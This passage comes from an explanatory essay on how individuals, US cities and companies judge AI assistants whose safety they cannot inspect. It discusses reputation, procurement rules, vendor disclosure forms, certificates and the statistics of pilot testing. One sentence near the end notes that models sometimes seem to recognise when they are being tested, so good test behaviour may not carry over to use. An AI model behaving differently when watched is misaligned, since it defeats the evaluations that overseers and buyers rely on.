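Paying influencers is a more direct way to buy attention. In 2022, Kim Kardashian agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $1.26 million to settle charges for promoting a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing that she had received $250,000 for the post. Her followers learned that the token existed and that she seemed to like it, but not whether it was a sound investment. An AI company could buy the same kind of attention for an assistant.

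Anthropic came first in both ratings and also paid for Super Bowl advertisements, so these results do not show that publicity is a bad sign.

### More scrutiny and more to lose

There is a good argument for trusting famous companies anyway. More people watch them, so someone is more likely to discover their faults, and they have more customers to lose if their faults are found. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such a case against an assistant that hardly anyone uses. Scrutiny is also about to become more formal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety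 auditors.

Scrutiny makes the absence of bad news more informative. Suppose that half of all assistants have a serious hidden fault. If a famous assistant has one, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will expose it within a year, but for an obscure assistant the chance is 10 per cent. After a year without bad news, the chance of such a fault drops from 50 to about 17 per cent for the famous assistant, but only to about 47 per cent for the obscure one. A buyer who knows nothing else about the two would be right to prefer the famous one.

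Reputation can also change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its grades partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when hiring or relations with regulators are at stake. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions of the index after publishing a more detailed framework. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had used its power to delay releases.

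But pressure hasn't kept the best-known companies to their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the graders found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. xAI fell from fourth to seventh while Meta rose, although more than two thirds of Zou's participants had heard of Grok. A company fears for its reputation only if it expects customers or regulators to react, and the download figures suggest that customers usually don't react much.

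The calculation about bad news also works only for faults that outsiders can find. If a company mishandles private conversations on its own servers, the chance of exposure may be as low for a famous assistant as for an obscure one, so a year without bad news would be little evidence that either is safe. The most famous companies haven't had such a year. The woman with the blood pressure tablets would benefit from the scrutiny they receive only if she found out what it uncovered, and she would then be relying on their safety records rather than their names.

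## How organisations buy AI they cannot inspect

Unlike a private customer, a procurement officer choosing for four thousand city employees can demand a safety record and refuse to buy without one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines how cities use that power, drawing on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts and asked interviewees to suggest colleagues. Large cities are overrepresented, and the interviews can't show how common any practice is. They covered licence plate readers and gunshot detectors as well as chatbots, but the cities bought all of these under the same rules they used for pencils and school buses.

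### From a need to a contract

A full purchase starts when a department needs something. The city publishes a request for proposals, which sets out its requirements and asks vendors how they would meet them. Officials score the proposals, watch demonstrations by the best few vendors, agree a contract with one and start using the product. An officer buying an assistant could bring up safety at any of these stages.

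| Step | What the officer could do about safety |
|---|---|
| Need | Rule out tasks that are too risky, such as advising residents on medicines |
| Request for proposals | Ask how often the assistant gives harmful answers and how the vendor measured this |
| Scoring | Score safety separately, or reject any vendor below a minimum |
| Demonstration | Choose the questions instead of leaving them to the sales staff |
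| Contract | Require notice of incidents, access for audits and compensation for harm |
| Use | Record errors and stop using the product if there are too many |

Johnson and colleagues interviewed a procurement specialist they call Liz, who showed them how her city had scored vendors for an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as its project plan and the qualifications of its team. They then met to compare scores and chose three vendors for live demonstrations.

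Adding safety to such a scorecard may not change the result. Suppose safety is one of five criteria. Vendor A gets 4 points for safety and 13 on each of the other four, a total of 56. Vendor B gets 14 for safety and 10 on each of the others, a total of 54, and loses. If safety counted double, B would win by 68 to 60. If the city rejected any vendor with fewer than 8 points for safety, A would be disqualified.

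Organisations can also set terms in the contract, but often before they have tried the system. Vendors kept some systems behind a paywall, so cities had to sign before using them, and the cities seldom renegotiated afterwards. Several interviewees regretted terms they had accepted before a system caused harm. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five phone calls for support.

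Many cities also had IT staff review purchases, though departments in some cities could skip this step. The reviewers usually looked at security, ease of use and whether the product worked with the city's other software. An assistant can pass all these checks and still give wrong answers, because the checks date from a time when officials could assume that software did what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

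### Purchases that skip most of the steps

City employees can often buy what they like with a government payment card if the price is below a threshold, which varies by city. A procurement director explained that these thresholds let a city concentrate on its riskiest projects, using price as the measure of risk.

Price is a poor measure of an assistant's risk. At 20 dollars a month, a subscription costs 240 dollars a year for one employee and 960,000 dollars for all four thousand. The larger purchase would normally attract a lot of scrutiny. But if the employees each bought their own, the city would be using the same product without anyone having compared it with another, and a free version wouldn't count as spending at all. Adrian, an IT director, recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed information about residents.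 IT staff in his city often had no way of knowing about such purchases. Another city put even donated products through a central review.

An employee buying an AI assistant with a payment card is in much the same position as the woman with the blood pressure tablets. Johnson and colleagues didn't study how such employees choose, but the employees may well rely on the same cues as other consumers, including a familiar name.

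A city can also skip its own competition by adopting a contract that another government has already agreed with the vendor, which is called piggybacking. This saves work, but the city often accepts the existing terms without negotiating. If the first government didn't ask about harmful answers, the cities that copy its contract probably won't have asked either.

Sometimes organisations get AI without choosing it. Vendors added AI features to software that cities were already paying for, and six of the 19 interviewees described trouble switching such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Cancelling is harder when a whole city depends on the software.

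Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Their interviews make this plausible, but they didn't count purchases.

### Figures that officials could not interpret

Many officials learned what AI could do from sales representatives. According to Johnson and colleagues, the representatives' demonstrations strongly influenced how cities saw AI's benefits and dangers. A demonstration is unlikely to reveal rare faults, even if the vendor doesn't choose the questions. An assistant that makes a serious mistake in one answer in a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of answering 20 randomly chosen questions without one.

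Some cities asked for performance figures instead, but didn't know how to interpret them. Jennifer, who managed a privacy programme, said her department asked vendors for a statistic called R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions match what happened. Nobody could tell her what value was good enough. The guidance available to cities deliberately left them to set such thresholds themselves. Vendors also tested their products on their own private data, so figures from different vendors weren't comparable.

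Even a percentage can be hard to use. If four thousand employees each ask an assistant ten questions a day, 95 per cent accuracy means 2,000 wrong answers a day. The officer would need to know whether those are mostly misspelled street names or wrong advice about benefits. She would also need to know who wrote the test questions and how hard they were, since a rival that scored 90 per cent on harder ones might be better.

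### A vendor that would not answer

Vendors often refused to provide information, including whether they would train their models on a city's data and how accurate their systems were for different groups of people. The outcome depended largely on who had the authority to stop the purchase.

Rebecca was the chief data and analytics officer of a city whose council had adopted a policy requiring AI reviews. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", an answer the policy defined as unacceptable, she refused to buy the product. In some other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards.

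Rebecca applied a simple rule, much as voters do when they look for a reason to reject a candidate, so she didn't have to interpret a difficult statistic. The rule works against a vendor that says nothing, but not against one that supplies an impressive number from a test nobody else can see. It also works only if the city can manage without the product.

Other vendors were more open. One told a city where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. A scorecard that simply deducted points for known faults would have penalised this vendor for its honesty.

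### What vendors write when cities ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, tried to make such questions routine. Its form, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about topics such as training data and test results. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of seven cities, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

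Kuehnert and colleagues scored the forms using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. A vendor got 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for a substantive answer. Two researchers scored each form separately and settled their disagreements afterwards. On training data, for example, a vendor that mentioned only "tens of thousands of images" got a 1, while one that said its chatbot had learned from public government webpages got a 2. That answer identified the kind of data but not which governments it came from.

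Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got a 2 and seven got full marks. On evaluation, 22 also got the lowest score. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of these included a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public set of test questions. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another answered the question about performance by saying how much time its product saved on writing reports.

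A low score shows that a vendor disclosed little, not that its product is dangerous. Vendors knew that competitors might read their answers, and some saw the form mainly as advertising. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it had learned from. A city that buys a chatbot from such a vendor may need to ask the model's developer about that data.

The vendors in the study had joined the coalition or wanted to sell to its members, so they were probably more willing than most to answer questions. Eight of the nine interviewed worked for businesses with 50 employees or fewer, typically selling specialised tools, so the forms are weak evidence of how a large provider such as OpenAI or Google would respond to the same questions.

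Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation rather than to settle whether a product is good enough. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect answers but made an honest attempt because it "felt safe in the relationship". Such trust can lead vendors to disclose information they would leave off a public form. It may also make the city more reluctant to reject a vendor over what the vendor discloses.

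### What a certificate covers

When vendors' answers are too vague, agencies often look for certificates, especially SOC 2 reports and ISO standards. Kuehnert and colleagues describe these as heuristics for judging whether a company has sound basic practices.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. The examination always covers security and may include other matters, such as privacy. ISO, an international standards body, publishes thousands of standards, and Kuehnert and colleagues don't specify which ones the agencies asked for. The best known for this purpose, ISO 27001, covers how an organisation manages information security, and the newer ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. However, a company can follow good procedures and still sell an assistant that gives bad advice.

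A certificate therefore helps the procurement officer judge one credence property, how the company handles employees' conversations, because an outsider has checked at least some of the company's controls. She can learn almost nothing from it about how often the assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job, and some of the officials in the seven cities said they wanted one. She can use a certificate to exclude vendors that lack it, but not to choose between those that have it.

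### What private companies look for

The evidence on private companies is less reliable, because much of it comes from businesses with an interest in the answers. The consultancy EY announced in March 2026 that companies ranked security first among the attributes they wanted in a technology supplier, though the question wasn't specifically about AI assistants. The analyst firm The Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they chose AI vendors. Expertise in AI came first (52 per cent), followed by data handling and privacy controls (51 per cent) and price (45 per cent). Futurum concluded that companies were putting expertise ahead of price, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so many respondents must have chosen more than one criterion.

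Judging by these answers, companies give safety some weight. But they were describing their priorities rather than making a purchase, and they mainly meant the safety of their own data. Neither result shows how much they care about harmful answers from an assistant, or about strangers whom someone might use it to defraud.

Many also lack the time to look closely. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports a survey of 123 senior managers and executives. Yen invests in companies that sell software to businesses, and wrote the article as advice for their founders. A third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of people or time to research and test new tools, and about 70 per cent didn't measure what AI was doing for them. Companies that don't measure the benefits of AI seem unlikely to count rare harms.

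Companies in this position often turn to people they already know. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Their project, MIT NANDA, develops technology for connecting AI agents, which the report promotes. When they sorted what executives said about choosing vendors, trust in the vendor came up most often. They also asked how leaders discovered AI products:

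| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing vendor partnerships | 20% |
| New integrations and partner referrals | 15% |
| Informal recommendations from peers | 13% |
| Referral by a board member or adviser | 10% |
| Conference demonstrations or panels | 9% |
| Industry publications or webinars | 6% |

Challapally and colleagues go further and say that referrals and existing relationships predict adoption better than a product's features do. They don't publish an analysis to support this, and a good product may also get more referrals.

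The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, found a similar preference for familiar suppliers when it surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that about 65 per cent preferred an existing supplier's product when there was one. They cited trust, compatibility with the systems they already had and easier purchasing. The executives weren't a random sample, and of the reasons they gave, only trust could have much to do with safety.

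### Whether fame plays any part

Neither study of public purchasing describes a city choosing a vendor for its prominence on social media, and none of the company surveys reports such prominence as a criterion. This is only weak evidence that it has no influence, because buyers, like users, may not know or admit their reasons. The named sources in the table above also add up to only 73 per cent. The rest is unsolicited pitches and an unexplained "other", which could include social media.

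Some evidence suggests that companies don't always buy the AI products that get the most attention online. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chat product in large companies, although much of the online discussion was about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is also well known, so this finding casts doubt on the importance of social media but not of a famous name.

Payment records are clearer evidence against the idea that organisations choose the most famous AI. Ramp, which handles expenses for businesses, tracks which AI providers its customers pay. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), 34.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic in April and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the figures for August at 43.8 and 39.8 per cent. Yet in Zou's survey of American users, nearly everyone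 had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT and only about four in five had heard of Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic's rise among businesses began before its dispute with the Pentagon, which made the company much better known shortly before it took the lead. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, and that in February, mostly before the dispute made the news, it was winning about 70 per cent of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI.

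These figures don't settle the matter for all companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that the index counts how many companies pay, not how much they spend. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, published in January, 78 per cent of large companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44 per cent used Anthropic's. Anthropic did best in software development, where a company can quickly see whether the code works. Its success there suggests that buyers can favour a less famous product when they can observe its quality, but it doesn't show whether they thought Claude was safer.

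Many companies also buy from more than one AI provider. Just over half of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in April, so at least about one in six must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Fame may have more influence before the procurement department gets involved. Challapally and colleagues found that 40 per cent of companies had bought a subscription to an AI model, but employees at more than 90 per cent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. Many of the most successful projects began with employees who already used ChatGPT or Claude. One lawyer still preferred ChatGPT for drafting after her firm had spent 50,000 dollars on a tool for analysing contracts. VentureBeat attributes some of OpenAI's early success with businesses to ChatGPT being consumers' default choice. If employees adopt an assistant because it is famous and their employer later buys it because they already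 use it, fame has influenced the purchase even if it was never a scoring criterion. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Closer to endorsements and incumbency

The cues organisations say they use are more like endorsements and incumbency in an election than like a name on a yard sign. A certificate is like an endorsement from someone who has inspected part of the product. Another city's contract is like an endorsement from a voter with similar interests, and an existing supplier is like an incumbent.

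In terms of Lupia and McCubbins's model of advice, another city is easy to trust but may not know much. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that it wants the same thing as the officer's city, and a 20 per cent chance that it knows which of two vendors is safer. By the formula given earlier, its choice is right 59 per cent of the time. If five such cities decided independently, the majority would be right about 67 per cent of the time. If four of them copied the first city's contract, their shared choice would still be right only 59 per cent of the time. An officer who sees five cities using the same vendor should therefore ask how many ran their own competition.

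The city knows whether an existing supplier answered the phone and admitted its mistakes, which is some evidence of how it will behave in future. The city has no such evidence about a famous newcomer. But the supplier's record comes from a different product, and a company that has run the payroll reliably for ten years may have no experience of preventing harmful medical advice. Existing suppliers may reduce the influence of a famous name, as incumbents did in Kam and Zechmeister's experiments, but the surveys can't show this because a supplier such as Microsoft is both familiar and famous.

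### The choice that is easiest to defend

A city procurement officer may also worry about being blamed if her choice goes wrong. Suppose a famous provider has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious incident during the contract and a lesser-known one has a 3 per cent chance. If an incident happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that her superiors will blame her for choosing the famous provider, and a 60 per cent chance that they will blame her for choosing the other. Her overall chance of blame is then 0.8 per cent with the famous provider and 1.8 per cent with the lesser-known one, even though the lesser-known one is safer for the city. It would have to bring its risk below about 1.3 per cent, a third of its rival's, to be the safer choice for her too.

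The officer may therefore choose a famous provider even if she doesn't believe it is safer, as long as she expects other people to find the choice reasonable. A certificate or another city's contract can protect her in the same way, whether or not she learns anything about the assistant from it.

Some interviews fit this account. An executive told Challapally and colleagues that the company would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI "than gamble on a startup". A head of procurement at a drug company asked "How do I justify it to my CEO" about a tool whose benefits would be hard to measure. But waiting for a known partner may be prudent, since startups fail and new software is expensive to connect. The head of procurement was worried about justifying the cost, not about being blamed for an unsafe product. None of the interviewees said they had passed over a safer product to protect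 themselves, although few people would admit to that.

Anthropic's growth among Ramp's customers counts a little against the idea that organisations buy the product that is easiest to defend. A year earlier, far more businesses were paying OpenAI, so OpenAI would have been the easier choice to defend, but many companies chose Anthropic anyway. They may have felt free to because they could pay for both, or because a bad choice of coding tool is easy to reverse.

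An experiment could test whether procurement officers choose famous vendors out of caution or to protect themselves from blame. Researchers could give officers the same two proposals, with an independent test favouring the lesser-known vendor, and tell a random half that they would have to defend their decision to an auditor. If that half chose the famous vendor more often than the others did, fear of blame would be the likely reason. They might instead choose the lesser-known vendor more often, because they could show the auditor its better test result.

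Whether a decision is defensible also depends on the rules. In many cities, an official who blocked a popular product because the vendor kept its test results secret would have had to justify the delay to colleagues. Rebecca could point to a policy her council had adopted, so in her city, buying the product would have needed an explanation instead.

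## What a buyer's own tests can show

A procurement officer who wants more to go on than a vendor's name can test the products herself. She can ask two assistants the same question on the same morning, hide the names from the people who mark the answers, and ask everything again after an update. Voters can't run a comparable test, because they can see what an incumbent did in office but never how the challenger would have handled the same budget or flood. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied couldn't develop their own AI systems, but testing a system mainly takes people who know the right answers to the city's questions.

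### A pilot, step by step

Suppose the officer is choosing between two assistants for employees who answer residents' questions. Before any demonstration, she writes down what the assistant will do and what counts as a serious failure. She counts a wrong deadline for claiming a benefit as serious, but not a misspelled street name. She also decides in advance how many serious failures the city will tolerate, because people find excuses for a product once they like it.

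Next she collects about 300 questions from old emails and calls, removing personal details but keeping the residents' own wording. A few questions should contain mistakes. Which? planted some in its own tests, as Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?*. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs (tax-free British savings accounts), when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

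Someone then has to write the correct answers before seeing what the assistants produce. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, when they tested six assistants on election questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit. They took their reference answers from official sources and included deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the law. When they also asked every question in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 per cent, so a city should test every language its employees will use.

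The officer runs both assistants with the settings employees will have and starts a new conversation for each question. The version she tests can matter a good deal. Laughlin reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did better than its Gemini assistant on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights. In an older test, Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The officer should also ask some questions several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

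To keep the marking blind, she removes the assistants' names and any formatting that could identify them, shuffles the answers, and has two employees mark each one separately. A familiar label changed which peanut butter people preferred, and a familiar assistant's name could easily change how employees mark a borderline answer.

She could borrow a marking scheme that Which? used for questions about personal finance. It gave up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. But a well-written answer that scored nothing for accuracy could still get 80 out of 100, so she should count serious failures separately. She could also count how often each assistant directs people to an official source. ChatGPT and Google's AI did this less than half the time when the States United Democracy Center tested them on voters' questions.

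If each mark takes three minutes, marking 300 answers from each assistant twice takes 60 hours. That is a modest amount of work when the contract could be worth 960,000 dollars a year.

A small group of employees then tries the assistants that pass. Forty employees might use two assistants over four weeks, with half starting on each and everyone swapping after two weeks. Employees check every answer before it reaches a resident. This stage shows how employees phrase questions when they are busy, and whether they stop checking once the assistant has been right for a while.

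At ten questions a day, the group would collect 8,000 answers in 20 working days. Someone outside the group should check a random sample of perhaps 400 against official sources, because the officer can't assume that answers nobody complained about are correct. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people who never learned the right answers kept believing an adviser that had always been wrong.

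After the city buys an assistant, the officer asks the same 300 questions whenever the provider updates it, and checks which results changed. If 12 answers have gone from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the update has probably made the assistant worse, since a split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 28. She should also hold back some questions that nobody has typed into the assistant, in case the provider trains its models on what customers enter.

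### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose one of the assistants gets through all 300 questions without a serious failure. If it fails at a rate p, and the questions are independent of each other, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

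Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant answers every test question without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of questions. With 300 questions, that is 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but an assistant that failed more than 1 per cent of the time would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300.

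| Clean answers in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance the test would catch a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance it would catch a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | nearly 100% | 95% |

An assistant that fails seriously once in 10,000 answers will therefore pass the officer's test 97 per cent of the time. If a thousand employees each ask it 20 questions a day, they will get about two serious failures a day. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 answers without a serious failure.

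A computer can ask 30,000 questions quickly, but marking the answers at one minute each would take 500 hours. The city could have a program mark them first. Suppose the program catches 80 per cent of serious failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers. From 30,000 answers, it would flag about 300 good ones and two or three bad ones, which an employee could check in a day. Because the program misses a fifth of the failures, the city would need 37,500 answers without a confirmed failure instead of 30,000.

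Finding enough different questions is harder. If the officer asks 30 questions ten times each and gets much the same answer to each question every time, she learns little more than if she had asked each one once. Thirty thousand small variations on a few hundred questions have the same weakness, and counting each one as a separate test in the 3/n rule would make the assistant look safer than her evidence supports.

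Cities could share the work of testing. If a hundred cities each tested the same version of an assistant on 300 different questions, they would have 30,000 answers in total. If the assistant failed on one question in 10,000, about three cities would find a failure and the other 97 or so would each report a perfect result. A city that heard only from a neighbour with a perfect result would be falsely reassured, so the cities would need to publish all their results together.

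Ordinary use can also reveal failures that a pilot misses, because a thousand employees would produce 30,000 answers in a day and a half. But someone has to notice the failures. If employees notice and report one in ten, the city would hear about roughly one serious failure a week. Few pilots could do as well, but by then residents may have acted on the nine that went unreported.

Comparing two assistants takes far fewer questions when both make frequent mistakes. If one is wrong a third of the time and the other a tenth of the time, about 50 questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If their failure rates are two in 10,000 and one in 10,000, the officer would need about 235,000 questions for the same chance. Her own tests can therefore distinguish a poor assistant from a decent one, but they can't show that one assistant is twice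 as dangerous as another when both rarely fail.

### When a test contradicts a reputation

Well-known assistants can differ enough for a small test to detect. In September 2025, Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI search tools, and its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The table compares the tools' scores with the share of British adults who had used each one to search for information, according to a Which? survey the same month. It leaves out Google's AI Overviews, which scored 70 but appeared for only 28 of the questions.

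| Tool | Had used it to search | Expert score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47% | 64 |
| Gemini | 22% | 69 |
| Copilot | 21% | 68 |
| Meta AI | 18% | 55 |
| Perplexity | less than 18% | 71 |

Among the four most used tools, the more popular one scored higher in four of the six pairs, though in one of them by only a single point. Perplexity, the least used of the five, scored higher than the other four, so the more popular tool scored higher in only four of the ten pairs overall. ChatGPT had more than twice as many users as any other tool and came second to last.

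Small differences in these scores mean little. If the marks for a single answer typically varied by 20 points, an average over 40 questions would have a margin of error of about six points, at least as large as the gap between Copilot and Perplexity. Meta AI's low score is less likely to be due to chance.

A combined score can also hide the failure a particular buyer cares about. Meta AI came last but detected the mistake about the ISA allowance, which ChatGPT and Copilot missed. Perplexity came first, but when asked about reclaiming tax, it gave links to high-fee companies alongside the free government service. For the woman with the blood pressure tablets, Meta AI's most worrying answer was probably its advice against vaping to quit smoking, which contradicted National Health Service advice.

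A larger test took place during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Gardner (2026), describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* how the nonprofit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven AI services about 63 close races. The researchers copied popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

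In a sample of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. Across the whole sample, 5.9 per cent of answers could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

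Anthropic came first in both safety ratings covered earlier, so a buyer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the assistant that did worst on these questions. The ratings mostly concern extreme risks, and they didn't predict how often the company's assistant would mislead someone about how to vote.

The nonprofit's announcement doesn't give the number of voting questions in the sample. It also doesn't specify whether the researchers used the consumer apps or the developer interfaces, which let programmers build a model into their own software. This could affect the results because, as de la Fuente and colleagues point out, developer interfaces may lack election safeguards that companies add to their apps.

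Whether a test should use the app or the developer interface depends on the buyer. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Anthropic planned to show election banners with voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. A private customer would see these banners in the app. But a city that builds its own chatbot for residents through the developer interface may have to add such protections itself, so it would learn more from testing that interface than the app.

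A buyer relying on an earlier test would have favoured the famous names. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked 150 ordinary voting questions in English in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 per cent. Models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61 and 66 per cent. Luck could easily explain the five-point gap between OpenAI and Google, but not their lead over the rest.

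These figures aren't comparable with the nonprofit's, because de la Fuente and colleagues also marked an answer down if it left out something a voter needed. They used developer interfaces for every company except Meta.

So ChatGPT came near the bottom of one test and at the top of another. It had a newer model by June 2026, and de la Fuente and colleagues had switched web search on. In its response to Which?, OpenAI recommended choosing the built-in search tool, which suggests that this setting matters. The questions also covered different subjects. An officer who found only one of the two tests could get a good or bad impression of ChatGPT depending on which one it was, so she has good reason to run her own questions with her own settings.

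### What customers' tests miss

Even questions from a city's own records may not match what people ask later. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting in a week analysed before the midterms. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the figure for Election Day at more than 5 per cent. A city that ran its pilot in the summer might have seen hardly any of the election questions that mattered most in November.

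Most people asked Claude for information, such as how to register, but in less prominent contests, such as those for judges, they were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. A test that covered only dates and documents wouldn't show how well an assistant handles requests for that kind of help. Real users also add personal details, ask follow-up questions and argue, which a list of single questions can't reproduce.

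The answer key may be wrong too. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its survey results. Innovating for the Public Good then searched the AI answers it had collected since July and found 869 that quoted one of the firm's polls (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Websites that compile polls had published the figures, so a careful marker in September would have accepted them as correct.

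Copilot gave 298 of these answers, ChatGPT 258 and Claude 147. ChatGPT repeated fake polls more often than Claude, although it had done much better on voting rules. Success on one kind of question is a poor guide to success on another, even when both are about the same election, so a buyer who knew only the results on voting rules might have wrongly expected ChatGPT to repeat fewer fake polls.

Test results also go out of date quickly. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. If it did, a test from the start of October would have been out of date by Election Day. The change may have been an improvement, but nobody could know that without testing again. A city can require its provider to announce updates, but a private customer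 may not notice them.

Models sometimes show signs of knowing that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

Customers can't check some properties, however many questions they ask. The officer could type an invented email address into a conversation and see whether anyone writes to it. A message would be strong evidence of a leak, but she could conclude almost nothing from not receiving one, because most ways of mishandling data wouldn't lead to a message. She can't see which of the provider's employees read conversations, how long the company keeps them or how well it protects its servers.

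A buyer can test only a little of what an assistant would do for a criminal. If she asks for help with 50 obvious frauds and it refuses every time, it could still help with up to 6 per cent of such requests, by the 3/n rule. Real criminals will also use more persuasive wording than she does and keep trying after a refusal.

### Who can learn what

A private customer can do a small version of the pilot in an evening. The woman could ask two assistants questions that are answered in the leaflet that came with her tablets, then check their answers against it. If an assistant gets a third of such questions wrong, ten questions have a 98 per cent chance of revealing at least one error. If it gets a tenth wrong, the chance is 65 per cent with ten questions and 96 per cent with 30. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, ten questions will probably reveal no errors.

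The leaflet makes this possible. Without a reliable source, she would be judging the answers by how convincing they sounded, and whether the assistant often makes errors would remain a credence property, which she couldn't check even after using it. An organisation has an advantage because it employs people who know the answers, and it can spend 60 hours on marking. The table shows roughly how much each kind of buyer can find out.

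| Property | One person with a reliable source | One city with a 300-question pilot | Many cities sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in about 1 answer in 10 | Yes, with about 30 questions | Yes | Yes |
| Serious failure in about 1 answer in 100 | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Serious failure in about 1 answer in 10,000 | No | No | Yes, with 30,000 varied questions |
| Refusal of obviously harmful requests | Very roughly | Roughly | Yes, for the wordings they try |
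| Handling of conversations on the provider's servers | No | No | No |

Almost any buyer who has a trustworthy source to check against can therefore detect common errors on familiar tasks by testing. An organisation can also detect failures that happen about once in a hundred answers. Rare failures remain a credence property, meaning one that buyers can't judge even after use, for anyone who tests alone. The handling of conversations remains a credence property for every customer, even if customers share their results.
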